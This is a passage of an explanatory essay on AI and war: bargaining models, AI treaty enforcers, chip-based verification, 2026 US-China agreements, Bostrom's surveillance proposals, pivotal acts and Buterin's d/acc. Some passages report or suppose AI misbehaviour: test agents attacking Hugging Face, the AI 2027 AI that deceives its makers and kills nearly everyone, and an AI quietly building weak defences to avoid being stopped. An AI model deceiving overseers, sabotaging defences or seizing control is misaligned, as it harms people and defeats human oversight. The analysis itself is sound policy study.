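The width of this range is the combined cost of the war, so as long as war costs something, some deal is better for both sides than fighting. This assumes that the governments don't enjoy gambling and can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks dividing the stakes is rarely the obstacle, since governments can add money or concessions on other issues to the deal. For example, the United States bought Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley considered buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war.

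Private information is a more serious obstacle. If A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60 percent, A will not accept a share of less than 0.7 and B will not accept less than 0.5, so no division satisfies both. They can't resolve the disagreement by telling each other what they know, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and may lose an advantage by revealing the truth. Russia underestimated the Japanese army before the two countries went to war in 1904. Japan could not correct the mistake by explaining how it planned to win, because the plan would then have been less likely to work.

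Fearon treats each country as a single decision-maker. He leaves out cases where leaders collect the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, although he considers this very important in practice. Erik Gartzke's article *War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a dispute turns violent depends partly on chance. If so, changing those conditions could make war rarer but could not guarantee peace in any particular crisis.

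### How a shift in power breaks the deal

Now suppose both countries know that A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.95. B still gets 0.3 by fighting now. If it waits, A will prefer war to any share below 0.85, so B can get at most 0.15. A would promise B 0.35 today, because it would keep 0.65 instead of the 0.5 it gets from a war. But A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong, so B attacks now. Fearon stresses that B may do this even if it doesn't fear an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

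B is in this position whenever the rise in A's chance is larger than the combined cost of war:

p₂ − p₁ > cA + cB

Here the rise is 0.35 and the combined cost is 0.2. A first-strike advantage creates nearly the same condition. If A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first but only 0.45 when B does, the gap of 0.3 is again larger than 0.2, and no division removes the temptation to strike. Bostrom's Type 2a vulnerability is an extreme case of this. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that both cases arise from a large, rapid shift in power that neither side can promise not to exploit.

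The speed of the shift matters because A can compensate B while it is happening. Suppose the territory produces its value gradually, and A lets B keep everything it produces until the shift is complete. With these numbers, B could prefer peace if that amounts to more than about 16 percent of the territory's total value. A shift that takes twenty years may leave room for such a deal, but one that takes six months almost certainly doesn't. AI that speeds up military research therefore makes peace harder to arrange.

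### Less to gain from conquest

Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of winning. If two countries have little to gain from each other, the relative cost is high even if neither expects much damage. In the example, if the territory were worth 60 percent less, each side's cost would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 of the territory's value. The combined cost would then be 0.5, which is larger than any possible rise from 0.6, since that can be at most 0.4.

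AI might reduce the gains from conquest by helping to develop substitutes for scarce resources, such as cheap clean energy to replace oil and new materials to replace some mined ones. But AI also makes other things more worth seizing, such as chip factories, data centres and the metals that chipmakers need. Robots could also make occupation more profitable, since an invader would no longer need the local population to run captured factories.

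Many wars are also fought for reasons other than wealth. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, "not a war of conquest". Cheap energy would do little to reassure a government that fears its rival's future strength.

### Surer defence and retaliation

Good defences reduce the advantage of striking first. If A's chance of winning is 0.65 when it attacks first and 0.55 when B does, any division that gives A between 0.55 and 0.65 is stable again. Secure retaliation instead makes war more damaging. The table shows how these changes affect the original example.

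| Situation | Cost to each side | Shares for A that beat war for both | Rise in A's chance that breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | More than 0.2 |
| Territory worth 60 percent less | 0.25 | 0.35 to 0.85 | None is large enough |
| Certain nuclear retaliation | 5 | Any | None is large enough |
| Robots do most of the fighting | 0.02 | 0.58 to 0.62 | More than 0.04 |

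Nuclear retaliation makes war unprofitable only if enough weapons survive a first strike, which depends mainly on submarines staying hidden. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American submarines first goes to sea, the technology would be fifty years ahead of what anyone had expected for the end of that submarine's life. The paper offers this as an illustration, not a prediction.

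Finding most of the submarines would not be enough for an attacker, because a single one can destroy many cities. If a country has ten at sea and its enemy has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each, the chance that at least one escapes detection is 65 percent. If the chance of finding each is 99 percent, it is still nearly 10 percent. A single breakthrough that revealed all of them at once would be more dangerous. A government that merely suspected such a breakthrough might put its missiles on higher alert or let software decide when to launch, which would make an accidental war more likely.

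AI could also leave the people who start a war with less to lose. Security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned of faster decisions, weaker political consequences and "riskless warfare". As the last row of the table shows, if each side loses only machines, far fewer deals are better for both than fighting, and a small shift in power is enough to break them.

### Could AI systems enforce a peace?

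Citizens can rely on each other's contracts because courts enforce them. The American states created an enforcer for themselves when they gave a federal government control of military power. Rival great powers have never trusted any institution enough to give it that control.

One speculative proposal is for rivals to agree on a settlement and give AI systems control of enough weapons to punish anyone who breaks it. An AI system might come with strong guarantees that it will follow the same rules indefinitely, whereas governments and generals change. The rivals could train it together and keep it in joint custody, so that neither could alter it alone. The system could also study both sides' military secrets and reveal only the likely outcome of a war, which would deal with the problem of private information.

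B would not have to trust the system completely. Suppose B expects a share of 0.4 if the system works and nothing if it fails. B then does better by relying on the system than by fighting now if the system is more than 75 percent reliable. But the system might fail in a worse way, by using its weapons against the countries it was supposed to protect. If B values that outcome at −10, the system has to be more than 99 percent reliable for B to prefer it to fighting.

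Nobody knows how to establish that level of reliability. Engineers can inspect every number in a model and still not know how it will behave in a crisis. One side could also sabotage the joint training without the other noticing, and any tool that checks for this would itself need checking. OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, which is a reason not to give such systems weapons.

Timing is also difficult, because the enforcer has to be ready before power shifts, and AI good enough for the job would probably speed up the shift. Supporters reply that agreements could start small and grow. An AI system could first inspect weapons sites without controlling any weapons, and each side could compare the system's reports with what its own spies had found. These inspections would be useful even if the agreement never went further.

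A settlement would also reflect the balance of power when the rivals signed it. The leaders of two strong countries could use it to divide the world at everyone else's expense, and an enforcer that never changes its rules would make the division permanent. Anyone who gained control of the enforcer could also abuse it.

### Can a powerful country promise restraint?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could bind itself without a world authority to enforce its commitments. They start from the possibility that AI gives the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to secure whatever outcome it wanted and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that this is technically possible, because the United States would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. But a rival that believed it was possible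 might attack first.

Spending money to show good intentions would not reassure the rival. An aggressive America would have even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack by the rival, so it would spend the same amount and wait. A public promise is a little better because breaking it damages a country's reputation, but a country that dominates the world may not care about its reputation. Intentions can also change with the next election, or as a result of having so much power.

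Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make aggression costly or impossible after the shift:

- **A deposit.** The United States would place something valuable under another party's control and lose it if it broke its promise. AI chips suit this purpose because Americans could keep using them remotely while they sat in a foreign country.
- **Weapons that can only defend.** An "active shield" would fire only in response to aggression, so nobody could use it to strike first.
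- **AI systems that refuse.** Developers would train American systems not to help violate another country's sovereignty.

In the earlier example, A can get 0.85 by fighting once it is strong, but only 0.65 by honouring its promise. The deposit therefore has to be worth more than 0.2, or $2 trillion if the territory is worth $10 trillion. If AI then makes the territory ten times more valuable, the same deposit is far too small. Depositing chips would partly solve this, because they might become more valuable as AI improves. America could try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack its rival and the host country at the same moment, because the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of war.

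The other two measures depend on technology that does not yet exist. An active shield has to use its sensors to recognise aggression, and an attacker could try to fool it. Users can often get today's AI systems to do things that developers trained them to refuse. Even a system that reliably refused to design weapons might help with ordinary research that leads to them. Rivals would also have to confirm that America had no secret system without these limits.

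The problem becomes easier under more realistic uncertainty. Suppose a rival values domination by America at −1,000 and a preventive war at −100, so it attacks if it sees more than a 10 percent chance of domination. It puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 50 percent, the chance that America gets it at 60 percent, and the chance that America would use it to dominate others at 50 percent. The product is 15 percent, so the rival attacks. If greater congressional control over the use of force, a deposit of chips and regular diplomacy reduce the last probability to 30 percent, the product falls to 9 percent and the rival does not attack. The best argument for the approach is that several weak measures can be enough when the rival is already unsure. But Patell and Guest warn that some of these measures could backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons, for example, might convince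 a rival that such weapons are close.

### When the power to commit helps an extortionist

A country that can commit itself to a promise can also commit itself to a threat. Suppose country A hands its army to an AI system with unchangeable orders to attack unless A gets 0.69 of the territory. Country B would get 0.31 by giving in and 0.3 by fighting, so it gives in. Without these orders, B could hold out for more, because A would also lose from a war.

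B could build the same machine and order it to attack unless B gets 0.49. The demands add up to 1.18, so if both machines are running, war is certain. Each country therefore has a reason to commit before the other finishes its machine. A small group could also use such a tool, by setting up an attack that will go ahead automatically unless somebody pays.

A country can protect itself from threats by binding itself never to give in, if it can make this known before it is threatened. But a threat that fails to change the country's behavior is still dangerous if a machine is certain to carry it out. Agreements on AI enforcers would therefore have to limit what anyone may commit to and forbid secret commitments. Compliance would be hard to verify, because the orders could be a few lines of text on a military computer.

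### Does the race for advanced AI lead to war?

Some people expect the first country with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower all the others with few losses of its own. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The doctrine relies on AI taking over AI research, so that a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. In the bargaining model, this would push one side's chance of winning close to 1 within months, which is about the worst case for peace. A second group in their survey expects humans to lose control of such systems, in which case no country wins the race. A third expects AI to transform the economy without letting one country overpower the rest.

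*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one country were pulling ahead in AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects. They would start with cyberattacks on the computers that train the models and, if necessary, bomb the data centres. A government that expects this has little reason to try for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which deters by punishment, sabotage deters by denial. In the example, sabotage would keep A's chance of winning at 0.6 without a full-scale war.

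To make the situation more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance how each side would escalate. Critics doubt that this would be enough.

**Rivals may not know when to act.** A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the software inside it, so rivals could miss a breakthrough that comes from a better algorithm on existing machines. False alarms are also dangerous. If a government has a 2 percent chance each month of wrongly concluding that its rival is about to win, the chance of at least one such mistake in five years is about 70 percent.

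**Sabotage may only delay an AI project.** Developers can keep copies of their models, spread the work over many sites and protect those sites better after each attack. If each successful attack delays a project by three months and a rival can carry out one every six months, the project still advances at half speed.

**The conflict may not stay limited.** Bombing a data centre is an act of war against a country that may have nuclear weapons. That country might also mistake an accident for sabotage. If misbehaving AI agents like those in the Hugging Face attack had hit a Chinese laboratory, Chinese officials would have had to decide quickly whether the American government was responsible.

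Researchers disagree widely on how likely preventive attacks are. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Sabotage probably discourages an open bid for dominance somewhat, but it also gives a country a strong reason to hide its progress and hurry.

Even without sabotage, an arms race can lead to war if it becomes too expensive. Powell points out that a government may prefer to fight once if that costs less than deterring its rival forever. Suppose deterrence costs 5 a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, paying that forever is equivalent to paying 100 today, so the government has a reason to start a war that would remove the threat at an expected cost of 60. An arms agreement that cut the annual cost to 2 would reduce the total to 40, making peace cheaper than war.

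### How good does verification have to be?

Racing can be the best choice for each country even if both would prefer to stop. Suppose each country values the outcomes as follows.

| Its own choice | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each country gets one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both stopped. Now suppose they agree to stop, and inspectors have a probability v of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to resume the race. A country that cheats gets 4 if it isn't caught in time and 1 if it is, so its expected payoff is 4(1 − v) + v, or 4 − 3v. This is less than the 3 it would get by complying if v is above one third, so quite weak inspections would be enough to make cheating unprofitable.

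But if winning the race alone is worth 100 instead of 4, v has to be above 98 percent. The dominance doctrine therefore makes an agreement both more valuable and harder to keep. If both governments believed they would lose control of such a system, winning would be worth less than 3 and neither would need inspectors. Each would still want to know that the other believed it.

Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* (2026) argues that nuclear agreements became possible when engineers learned to count warheads and measure enriched uranium. The closest equivalent to warheads and uranium in AI is the specialised chip. These chips are expensive, only a few companies can make them, and training a leading model takes thousands of them.

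### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft a treaty that relies on these facts. MIRI thinks that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

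The treaty limits the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Under 10²² | No restriction |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so training another like it would be illegal. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need regular physical access, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this checking.

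Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are leading Nvidia chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed, they would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A single hidden cluster is therefore a minor threat, but a hundred of them working together efficiently could reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ in two weeks.

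Better algorithms would weaken the limits. If the number of operations needed for a given ability halves every year, then after five years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The research ban is the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher with a new idea is much harder to find than a warehouse full of chips. AI that does research on its own would make banned research even harder to detect.

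In the bargaining model, the treaty avoids the problem of binding a dominant country by preventing any country from becoming dominant. Both leading countries would have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain a couple of years. They accept that the treaty would give up useful technology, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. They believe the treaty would work if governments adopted it today, but waiting makes it harder because chips spread and algorithms improve.

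Inspections could also reveal commercial or military secrets. Patell and Guest describe methods for verifying claims about AI systems as relatively new. They cite an estimate that flexible controls built into chips could take several more years to develop. An agreement to count chips and report large data centres could start sooner and would make a secret project harder.

### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

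On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It has no legal force, so a company that ignores it pays no fine and keeps whatever it gains by doing so. The accord might still have some effect if customers or investors abandon a company that fails an audit. But it does not cover foreign competitors, so it does not change the race between countries.

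The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements in which both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits". On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

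Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China's state news agency said more generally that Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Neither account mentions inspections. Violations could be very hard to detect, since a human who approves every AI recommendation within seconds is still technically involved.

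The incident channel may be more useful, even though it has no enforcement either. It lets either government explain an accident before the other treats it as an attack, and both gain from using it honestly in that situation. It works less well after a deliberate attack, because the government responsible would also claim it was an accident. Shared testing methods could later help inspectors by giving both countries the same way to measure what a model can do.

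A binding treaty seems far off. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough at the meeting, which came days after the US placed new limits on China's access to AI technology.

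Unlike the voluntary commitments, those limits change payoffs by law. They make it more expensive for China to compete and may lengthen the American lead. But if Chinese leaders believe in the dominance doctrine, a longer American lead gives them more reason to act before it becomes decisive. A promise of restraint or an offer of mutual inspections could reduce that danger, but the two governments have so far kept the chip dispute largely separate from the safety talks. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

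## Does reliable prevention require a single controller?

Bostrom argues that general protection against dangerous inventions requires overcoming limited global governance, such as when two governments can agree on talks but not on inspections. He argues that it also requires giving every state the power to stop any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees such concentrated power as a source of danger and would rather make the world harder to attack.

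### Why targeted measures leave gaps

Bostrom argues that censorship can delay a dangerous idea, but someone else may discover it independently. Restricting materials helps with nuclear weapons because few people can get plutonium, but it would be useless if the ingredients were already in every kitchen. He wants a measure that would also work against a threat nobody has thought of yet, and the only candidate he finds is watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

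Interception would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose 8,000 people worldwide belong to the apocalyptic residual and each makes one attempt. If police stopped 99.9 percent of these attempts, about eight would still get through. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, police could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000.

Prevention also has to work everywhere. If each of 195 countries independently had a 99 percent chance of running an adequate system, the chance that all of them did would be only 14 percent. Bostrom therefore wants global institutions strong enough to compel a reluctant state. He compares a country that refuses because it values privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

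Surveillance would do little to stop two governments from attacking each other when each is tempted to strike first. Bostrom thinks it could easily make this problem worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own citizens. He relies on global governance alone to prevent such attacks.

None of this is a recommendation. Bostrom sets most of the downsides aside and warns readers not to take the omission as a sign that they are weak.

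### What would the High-tech Panopticon cost?

Bostrom illustrates this kind of policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time, including what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. (The names are presumably ironic.) People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the officers.

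Bostrom says that if the cost of monitoring fell to about $140 per person a year, the world could cover everyone for less than 1 percent of its GDP. This is true only if world GDP is above $14,000 per person. It was roughly $11,000 at market exchange rates when the paper came out in 2019, so the share would have been about 1.2 percent. It has since risen to around $14,000, so the claim is now about right. Monitoring 8 billion people would cost $1.1 trillion a year.

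The $140 is much less certain, because Bostrom offers it only as an example. Cameras and computing keep getting cheaper, but officers don't. If the software sent one innocent scene per wearer per week to an officer, who spent five minutes on it, the world would need about 20 million officers. At $20,000 a year each, they would account for $50 of the $140. In countries where GDP is $1,000 a head, the tags would take 14 percent of it, so richer countries would have to pay. However, Bostrom expects large savings from nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

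Building such a system in time would be harder than paying for it. It would take years, while a newly discovered vulnerability might leave only days or hours to respond. Bostrom suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused, though he accepts that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intends to activate the system. As one safeguard, he proposes requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate.

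### Could an AI do the job?

A superintelligent AI might need none of the millions of officers that the Panopticon requires. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described such an AI in the "Sysop Scenario", part of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). In this scenario, a benevolent AI becomes the "underlying operating system" of the solar system. People can do whatever they like with the matter they own, but if someone tries to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt fails with an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admits that this picture is childishly human, but he uses it to show that an all-powerful AI need not be meddlesome.

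He has two arguments for having one such system rather than many independent ones. The first is that the more systems are built, the more likely it is that at least one will be an aggressor. If a hundred communities each build their own superintelligence, and each system has a one in fifty chance of being an aggressor, the chance that none of them is an aggressor is only 13 percent. This argument assumes that an aggressor can defeat at least some of the others.

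The second argument for a single controller applies even if defence always beats attack. An evil ruler could then create and torture countless victims behind defences that no outsider can break. Yudkowsky calls this a "hell polis", after the self-governing communities in a Greg Egan novel. A single system underlying all the communities could prevent it.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to judge this conclusion for itself after learning the facts, rather than have programmers build it in. If someone showed that neither problem was real, or that a Sysop would not help, he would see no reason to have one. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he later imagined a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it. Goertzel, another AI researcher, preferred a less powerful guardian he called an "AI Nanny", and thought Yudkowsky's plans extremely speculative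 even compared with that proposal.

A Sysop would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI, and it need not keep anyone under surveillance. Conversely, 195 governments could each run a Panopticon without forming a singleton. The case for surveillance is therefore separate from the case for a single controller, although Bostrom's worst scenarios require both intensive policing and some authority above the states.

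### One act that stops every rival

Some people hope that a single intervention could replace permanent control. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes the original definition of a "pivotal act" as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, the term often refers to a plan in which the first group to build a powerful, obedient AI uses it to shut down every other such project. Yudkowsky's best-known example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes his argument that burning GPUs, unlike politically acceptable measures, would stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

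Destroying the chips once would only work temporarily, however. If factories could replace them in three years, the group would have to find a lasting solution by then or destroy the new chips too. If it kept doing this, it would be close to a singleton.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch attacks the idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He breaks the usual argument into three claims:

1. Powerful AI could cause human extinction if its developers don't align it very carefully with human values.
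2. If the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build it unsafely.
3. The first group should therefore use its AI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepts the first claim. He also accepts the second if "the first group" is changed to "the world". But he thinks the third doesn't follow, because the group doesn't have to act alone. On the way to such a powerful AI, the group will probably build weaker systems with surprising abilities. It can show these to influential people outside the industry, who can then help bring in regulation.

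Critch also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The group has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and they may come to distrust each other as well. Departing staff tell competitors, who fear an attack and take more risks to get ahead. If the group does succeed, its members will feel pressure to strike before anyone can stop them, on the advice of an AI that might be deceiving them. Critch does want humanity to have some way to disable out-of-control AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan it. His follow-up recommends a process that involves many people and institutions.

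One reader replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour a pivotal act usually know that regulation would be better, but they don't expect governments to act. The events of 2026 offer some evidence for both sides. Within about three months of the Hugging Face attack, the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel and six companies had signed an accord, but nobody can enforce either agreement. Critch's warning about fear looks stronger than his optimism about regulators, because a government that learned of a plan to destroy its chips would have an obvious reason to attack first.

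### Armour for the sheep

The name of Buterin's programme, d/acc, stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he describes what goes wrong if any part is missing. Without the emphasis on defence, there is a constant danger of catastrophe, or of someone becoming everyone's protector and never stepping down. Without acceleration, whoever secretly ignores a slowdown gets ahead. Without decentralization, the result may be Bostrom's freedom tag, and the people at the centre can themselves be the source of the risk. His examples include the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that COVID-19 was airborne.

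Vitalik Buterin believes that free societies do best where defence is easy. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, he contrasts Switzerland, protected by its mountains, with the Mongolian steppes, where people had to conquer or be conquered. He wants technology to make the rest of the world more like Switzerland. The historical evidence is suggestive at best, since Afghanistan is also mountainous but is not a free society.

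Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that defence should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". Stopping every attacker takes a hegemon with universal surveillance, and a hostile AI could take over such a system and use it to attack. Buterin is responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, an AI that has deceived its makers kills nearly everyone in 2030 by releasing a dozen slow-acting pathogens.

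Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover farmland with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install filters and lamps in buildings. He suggests that better air could cut transmission fourfold, instant testing threefold and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Multiplying these gives an 18-fold cut, and his own range is 10- to 20-fold.

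He says this would stop even measles. If each measles patient would otherwise infect 12 people, an 18-fold cut reduces that number to 0.7, but a tenfold cut leaves it at 1.2, and the outbreak keeps growing. The fourfold cut from cleaner air is also ambitious, since lamps in every shared room cut total transmission by only 42 percent in the earlier classroom example.

The defences may not need to be that good, though. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it. Buterin says this works only if the AI does not control all the local forces that provide physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

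### Will anyone build the armour in time?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armour is better when there is a choice. But he points out that we deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He would decide case by case. For superintelligence, he thinks it matters most that the most powerful systems are trustworthy, even if some weaker ones are not.

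Kokotajlo's main doubt is about who would build the defences. Buterin's argument relies on a second AI that sides with humanity and is nearly as strong as the first. In the scenario's worst ending, developers never learn to make an AI loyal to anyone, so no such ally exists. Kokotajlo fears that even a loyal AI would lose if it were six months behind.

Others in the same discussion raised related problems. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions caused by AI, if defence really tends to come first. Abram Demski pointed out that AI systems would themselves be building the defences, and could quietly make bad ones. Tom Davidson was more hopeful, and thought a six-month lag would be tolerable because physical infrastructure takes years to build. He also suggested that a company could compare its AI's list of promising defences with a list from human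 experts and investigate what the AI had left out. Kokotajlo answered that a clever AI could spend heavily on impressive projects and neglect only those that would stop it, without anyone being able to prove bad intent.

Buterin did not reply in that discussion, but he had already addressed part of the problem. He concedes that many of his defences are unrealistic on a short timeline, and *d/acc* proposes two ways to gain time. The milder one is legal liability for harm done by AI. It could extend to the owners of any equipment an AI takes over, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

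The stronger one is a pause button. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all signed a permission every week. Each signature would cover every chip in the world or none, so no government could exempt its own army. The bodies could remove 90 to 99 percent of the world's computing power for a year or two by refusing to sign.

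Buterin calls this a stopgap because he expects that in five years a laptop will be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. That seems too fast for training. A leading model trains on tens of thousands of chips, each much faster than a laptop, so the computing required to train one would have to fall more than tenfold every year. But a slower decline would still weaken the limit over time.

Buterin has no comparable answer for a world in which all the best AI systems are hostile. He advises avoiding that situation by spreading AI widely enough that nobody gets far ahead. His view and Kokotajlo's partly overlap. Kokotajlo also considers it dangerous to build one AI hegemon, and he wants international coordination with about as much central authority as the UN Security Council. Buterin supports a treaty on the most advanced hardware, but he still favors decentralization. In a May 2026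 conversation, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

### Five measures compared

The table applies four questions to measures from across this debate. The row on chips describes Buterin's weekly signatures.

| Measure | Does it need a continuing operator? | Does it watch individuals? | Can someone use it for coercion? | Can the people it protects switch it off? |
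|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | Only local maintenance | No | Hardly | Yes, building by building |
| Verified software | Only for updates | No | A little, if devices reject unapproved software | Usually, by installing something else |
| DNA-order screening | Yes, at each supplier | Customers only | Yes, by refusing lawful orders | Only by changing the law |
| Limits built into chips | Yes, three signatories | No | Yes, by threatening to withhold a signature | Only through the signatories |
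| Universal surveillance | Yes, constantly | Everyone | Very easily | No |

Much of the rest of the table follows from the last column. Clean air protects the potential victim, so it can be voluntary. If 30 percent of owners turned off their lamps, the 42 percent cut in transmission would shrink to about 29 percent, which is still useful. But if 30 percent of people could take off their surveillance tags, would-be attackers would be among them, and the system would miss the people it was meant to detect.

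Efforts to clean indoor air are also cheap to start. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many such protections need "zero authoritarianism" and perhaps $5 billion of public money at most. That could pay for research and early orders but not for equipping every building. It would come to about $850 for each of the nearly 6 million commercial buildings in the United States alone.

DNA screening and chip limits are harder to classify. Both act on attackers, but only when they have to buy something. Bostrom would strengthen DNA screening by having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Fewer companies would leave fewer gaps in screening, but each would have more power to turn away a legitimate laboratory. Buterin's chip scheme involves a similar tradeoff. Any one of the three bodies can stop a dangerous project, but it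 can also block the whole industry to extract concessions. If a scheme also registered chips and tracked their location, its operators would know more about who owns them.

### Which threats need a controller?

Limiting climate change doesn't require a single controller, because governments can hold polluters accountable after they pollute. States have to cooperate, but they did that to protect the ozone layer without a world government. Stopping a pandemic doesn't require a single controller either, if clean air, testing and vaccines can bring transmission low enough, because those measures work regardless of who released the pathogen. A single controller is also unnecessary for preventing any computer attack that depends on a flaw engineers have proved absent.

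When a threat requires rare inputs, several operators can share the work of preventing it. Suppliers can screen DNA orders, a few funders can refuse to pay for mirror bacteria, and inspectors from rival countries can count chips. This takes real authority over a small number of organisations, but not over everyone. Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures like these, and his list includes better air filters, so he and Buterin could agree on much of what to fund in the near term.

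Decentralised defence still has no good answer to three threats. One is a hostile AI far more capable than any other. Surveillance of citizens wouldn't help, and an AI controller would help only if it were trustworthy, but making an AI trustworthy is the original problem. The best chance is to act earlier, while developers still need large numbers of chips.

Another is cruelty behind strong defences. Stronger defences would make Yudkowsky's hell polis worse, since those that protect a free country would also protect a tyrant from anyone who wanted to rescue his victims. Only an authority with access to every territory could reliably prevent such cruelty.

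The last is Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb, or any other weapon that people can make from common materials and can't defend against. Buterin admits that his arguments about biology don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, although he expects defences against those to be easier to work out. If he is wrong about either, and the means to make it become widely available, intensive surveillance may be the only way left to prevent an attack. Governments would have to build the surveillance system before they knew whether such a weapon was possible.

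## What happens if the means of prevention are captured or fail?

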